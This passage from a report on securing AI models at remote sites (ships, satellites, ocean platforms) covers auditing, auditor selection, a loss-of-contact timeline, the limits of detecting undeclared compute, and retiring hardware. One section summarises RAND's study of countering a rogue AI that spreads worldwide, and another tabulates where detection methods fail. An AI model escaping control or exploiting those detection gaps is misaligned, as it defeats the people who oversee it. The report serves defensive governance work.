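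| Seals | Photographs | Handling them and opening servers | Photographs at sea; final inspection before launch |
| Interviews | Video calls | Private conversations | Interviews with ground staff |

An uncrewed ocean platform has nobody aboard to photograph its tamper seals. An owner of several platforms could instead tow one in each quarter for a full inspection, with the auditor choosing which one.

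### Whether anyone can audit a satellite

In *When Satellites Think for Themselves*, Loring (2026) argues that AI governance assumes systems can be audited and that "Orbit breaks that assumption." A customer can't reach the hardware, watch it in real time or verify that it has deleted data. Loring, a lawyer, advises renegotiating any audit right that assumes physical access, because it is effectively unenforceable in orbit.

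He is right about physical inspection, but his recommended remedies include remote attestation and certification before launch, which are forms of audit. Most of the steps above still work. The auditor can count the chips and examine the servers at the factory, and nobody is likely to add a chip after launch. The cheapest attacks on protected processors require physical access to the server, so attestation may be more trustworthy from orbit than from the ship, although attackers could still exploit flaws in it through software. The size of the solar panels also limits how much computing the satellite can do.

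Replay could be a bigger problem, because many satellites exist to reduce the data that has to be sent down. *AI just reached production in European space* (David, 2026) describes a system from Ubotica that reduced a two-gigabyte image to a couple of hundred bytes about the ships in it. An executive at another company, D-Orbit UK, recommended deleting the original image afterwards. If the operator does that, nobody can check whether the model missed a ship.

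At the same conference, Stewart Hall of the space company Telespazio said European militaries must be able to trace any decision to an accountable person. A satellite that serves them should keep a random sample of its original images. Sending one image to the ground takes 80 seconds at 200 Mbit/s.

A dishonest operator remains hard to catch, because everything the auditor learns after launch comes over the operator's radio link. The auditor can fit a meter that signs its own readings, which makes them difficult to forge but doesn't stop the operator from withholding them. The contract should therefore treat a long gap in the readings as a failed audit.

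### Secret content, and who chooses the auditor

A navy can allow an audit without letting its data leave the site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes running replays on a separate, isolated server. At a secret site, a cleared auditor could bring in that server, replay requests on it and leave it behind. The developer would receive only the number of requests tested and the number that failed. The power readings should stay on site too, because they show when the navy is busy. Chemical weapons inspectors accept similar limits, such as letting a host cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection.

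The choice of auditor matters as much as the method. If the site holder chooses and pays, the auditor has a reason to be lenient so that it is hired again. Shipping already has this problem, since owners pay the classification societies that certify their ships and can switch to another. A developer's auditor might favour the developer in a dispute or pass it the site holder's secrets.

An experiment with factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

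The institute and the developer could do something similar on a small scale. Each could approve several firms, and they could draw the auditor by lot from the firms on both lists. Both would pay into an account before the voyage so that neither could withhold the fee over a bad result. The developer should pay most of the cost of auditing a sealed copy, since the seal mainly protects its business. For a naval system, a government body with cleared staff may be the only acceptable auditor, but it shouldn't report to the commander who uses the model.

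### When the ship goes silent

The agreed plan is to call the captain on a separate phone or radio after 12 hours of silence. If the captain answers and gives the agreed password, the ship probably has a broken antenna. If nobody answers on any channel, the crew may be in danger, and the duty manager should call the coastguard before thinking about the model. Waiting makes the search much harder because a ship travelling at 15 knots could be up to 333 km from its last known position after 12 hours and 2,000 km away after 72, which makes the search area 36 times larger.

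The duty manager should ask the satellite company for the terminal's last position, when it last made contact, whether it has tried to reconnect, and whether anyone suspended it. The company should leave the account active, because the next connection could provide the terminal's position or carry a call for help.

The developer should set the key service to refuse further keys to the ship and raise an alarm if any of the ship's chips requests one. The timeline below assumes that the ship was running a sealed copy on its six-hour lease and that nobody aboard responds.

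| Hours of silence | People ashore | The ship, if its software works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Save the last position, logs and hashes | The sealed model continues |
| 6 | Check whether other ships on the network are silent too | The sealed model has stopped and wiped its key; the open model takes over |
| 12 | Try the captain, call the coastguard, ask the satellite company for the last position, block new keys | Administrators' rights lapse |
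| 24 | Tell the police, the insurer and the chip supplier; ask ports along the route to look for the ship | The open model continues |
| 48 | The developer briefs its government and prepares for a stolen copy | The open model continues |
| 72 | The developer treats the sealed weights as copied | Scientists' rights lapse |

By hour 72, the sealed model should have been off for at least 66 hours. If somebody extracted the weights, they most likely did it while the model was running, so waiting three days doesn't protect anything and only avoids a damaging false alarm. The developer can block keys at hour 12 because that is easy to reverse, but a warning to a government that a High model may be in criminal hands is harder to take back.

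The developer should stop waiting and assume a copy exists as soon as it learns that someone seized the ship with the model running, or that one of the ship's registered chips has responded from another location. If thieves took servers that were switched off, they have an encrypted file without the key, and the developer can usually treat the weights as safe after removing those chips from the approved list. The developer doesn't need to make this decision for the open model because anyone can download it.

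Once the developer treats the weights as copied, it should warn the people most exposed to misuse and watch for anyone selling access to the model. Other ships that carry the same model can keep using it, though sealing their copies now protects much less. If the missing ship returns, the developer should keep withholding the key until an outside inspector has examined the rack and its logs.

A captain who sees a boarding party coming should switch off the computer rack at its breaker, so that the captors get only the encrypted file. Nobody should risk their life to do this.

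The law may also set deadlines. Loring asks how an operator can report a breach of personal data within EU privacy law's 72-hour limit if its satellite is out of contact for that long. The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, and the first report can be incomplete. Losing contact probably doesn't count as becoming aware of a breach, but news of a boarding might. The institute should also ask its export lawyer at hour 24 whether it has to report the missing chips.

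### Finding computing that nobody declared

These procedures all depend on somebody knowing that the site exists. Most research on finding undeclared sites is about enforcing treaties on large training runs, so it deals with facilities far bigger than a ship's computer room.

Satellite images work well for identifying large sites on land. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It cites a classifier that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

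Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to look. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that searches of public sources can miss sites below 100 MW.

| Method | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Below about 10 MW |
| Electricity records | Ambiguous even at 10 MW; at 100 kW, a site looks like millions of other US customers |
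| Power meter at a suspected site | No size limit given; needs access to the supply |
| Heat under water | Even 150–200 MW is hard to detect outside shallow, calm water |
| Sound under water | Beyond roughly 5–20 km from a cluster of 150–200 MW |
| Chip records | No fixed size; small buyers leave fewer traces |
| Radio and other electromagnetic emissions | No size limit given; sensors must be close |

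A site that generates its own power doesn't appear in an electricity company's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors can produce more. A meter can still help once inspectors suspect a site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), a detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from simulated readings of a whole facility's power. It relies on a roughly once-a-second rhythm in power use that occurs when many chips train a model, but not at a site that only answers requests.

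*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommended infrared imaging for finding hidden data centres. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) are less hopeful about using it to find sites on the seabed, because currents disperse the heat before it reaches the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but ships and wind farms make the same sound. Teague and colleagues think the best chance of detecting a site comes during construction and maintenance, because only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables. Tracking those ships would not reveal a floating platform that makes its own power and uses a satellite link, because it needs no cable.

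Chip records can be used whatever the site looks like. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to an owner. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and the million untraced chips would be enough for tens of thousands of ships like the vessel.

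Monitoring network traffic is a good way to find people using hosted models. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called monitoring connections to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." A model that runs on board doesn't make those connections, so this method won't find it. A nearby receiver may detect a terminal from its radio signal, but not what is connected to it.

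According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposed treaty would cover clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s. A cluster at that threshold is about the size of the vessel's computer room and less than 1/600 the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. To monitor clusters that small, governments would have to rely on tracking chips from the time they leave the factory, inspecting suspicious sites and protecting people who report them.

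### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

RAND, the research organisation that developed the security scale for model weights, has also examined what the US could do if an AI spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer (2025) considers three responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* and finds none likely to be reliable or effective.

Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but buildings and modern equipment might protect many computers. The pulse could also wreck power grids, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't work completely, because the network has so many alternative routes. The third option is to release specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue AI or delete it.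 Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of those programs too.

The study leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Off-grid sites would make the global options even less effective, since a model with its own generator can keep running without the grid or the internet. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such an emergency. For remote sites, that planning could start by listing where they are and who can reach each breaker.

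### Retiring the hardware

When the vessel's deployment ends, the institute should copy the logs ashore and let the auditor finish. The developer can then destroy every copy of the key for that ship's sealed weights, including backups. This is called *cryptographic erasure*. It takes seconds and makes the encrypted file useless unless somebody has already extracted the key or the weights.

The logs, research images and any retrained model files need to be wiped. Overwriting isn't enough on flash drives, which keep spare copies of data where normal programs can't reach. The technician should use the drive's own sanitising command and shred any drive that doesn't respond. A witness from outside the institute should record the serial numbers and sign the result. The signed record proves what happened to those drives, but it doesn't rule out earlier copies.

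The GPUs lose the contents of their memory without power, so the institute can sell them. Before the sale, the developer should remove them from its list of approved chips. The sale may need an export licence, and the institute should keep the buyer's details in case inspectors later ask where the chips went.

Some hardware is never recovered. Teague and colleagues note that operators can't repair a failed server in a sealed undersea pod until they retrieve the whole pod. Operators can't remotely wipe a failed drive, and a dead satellite may stay in orbit for years before it burns up. The operator of such a system should encrypt every drive from the start and keep the keys on land, so that destroying the keys makes the data unreadable wherever the drives are. If a platform sinks while its model is running, the developer should block the platform's keys and check whether anyone could have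 boarded it before it sank.
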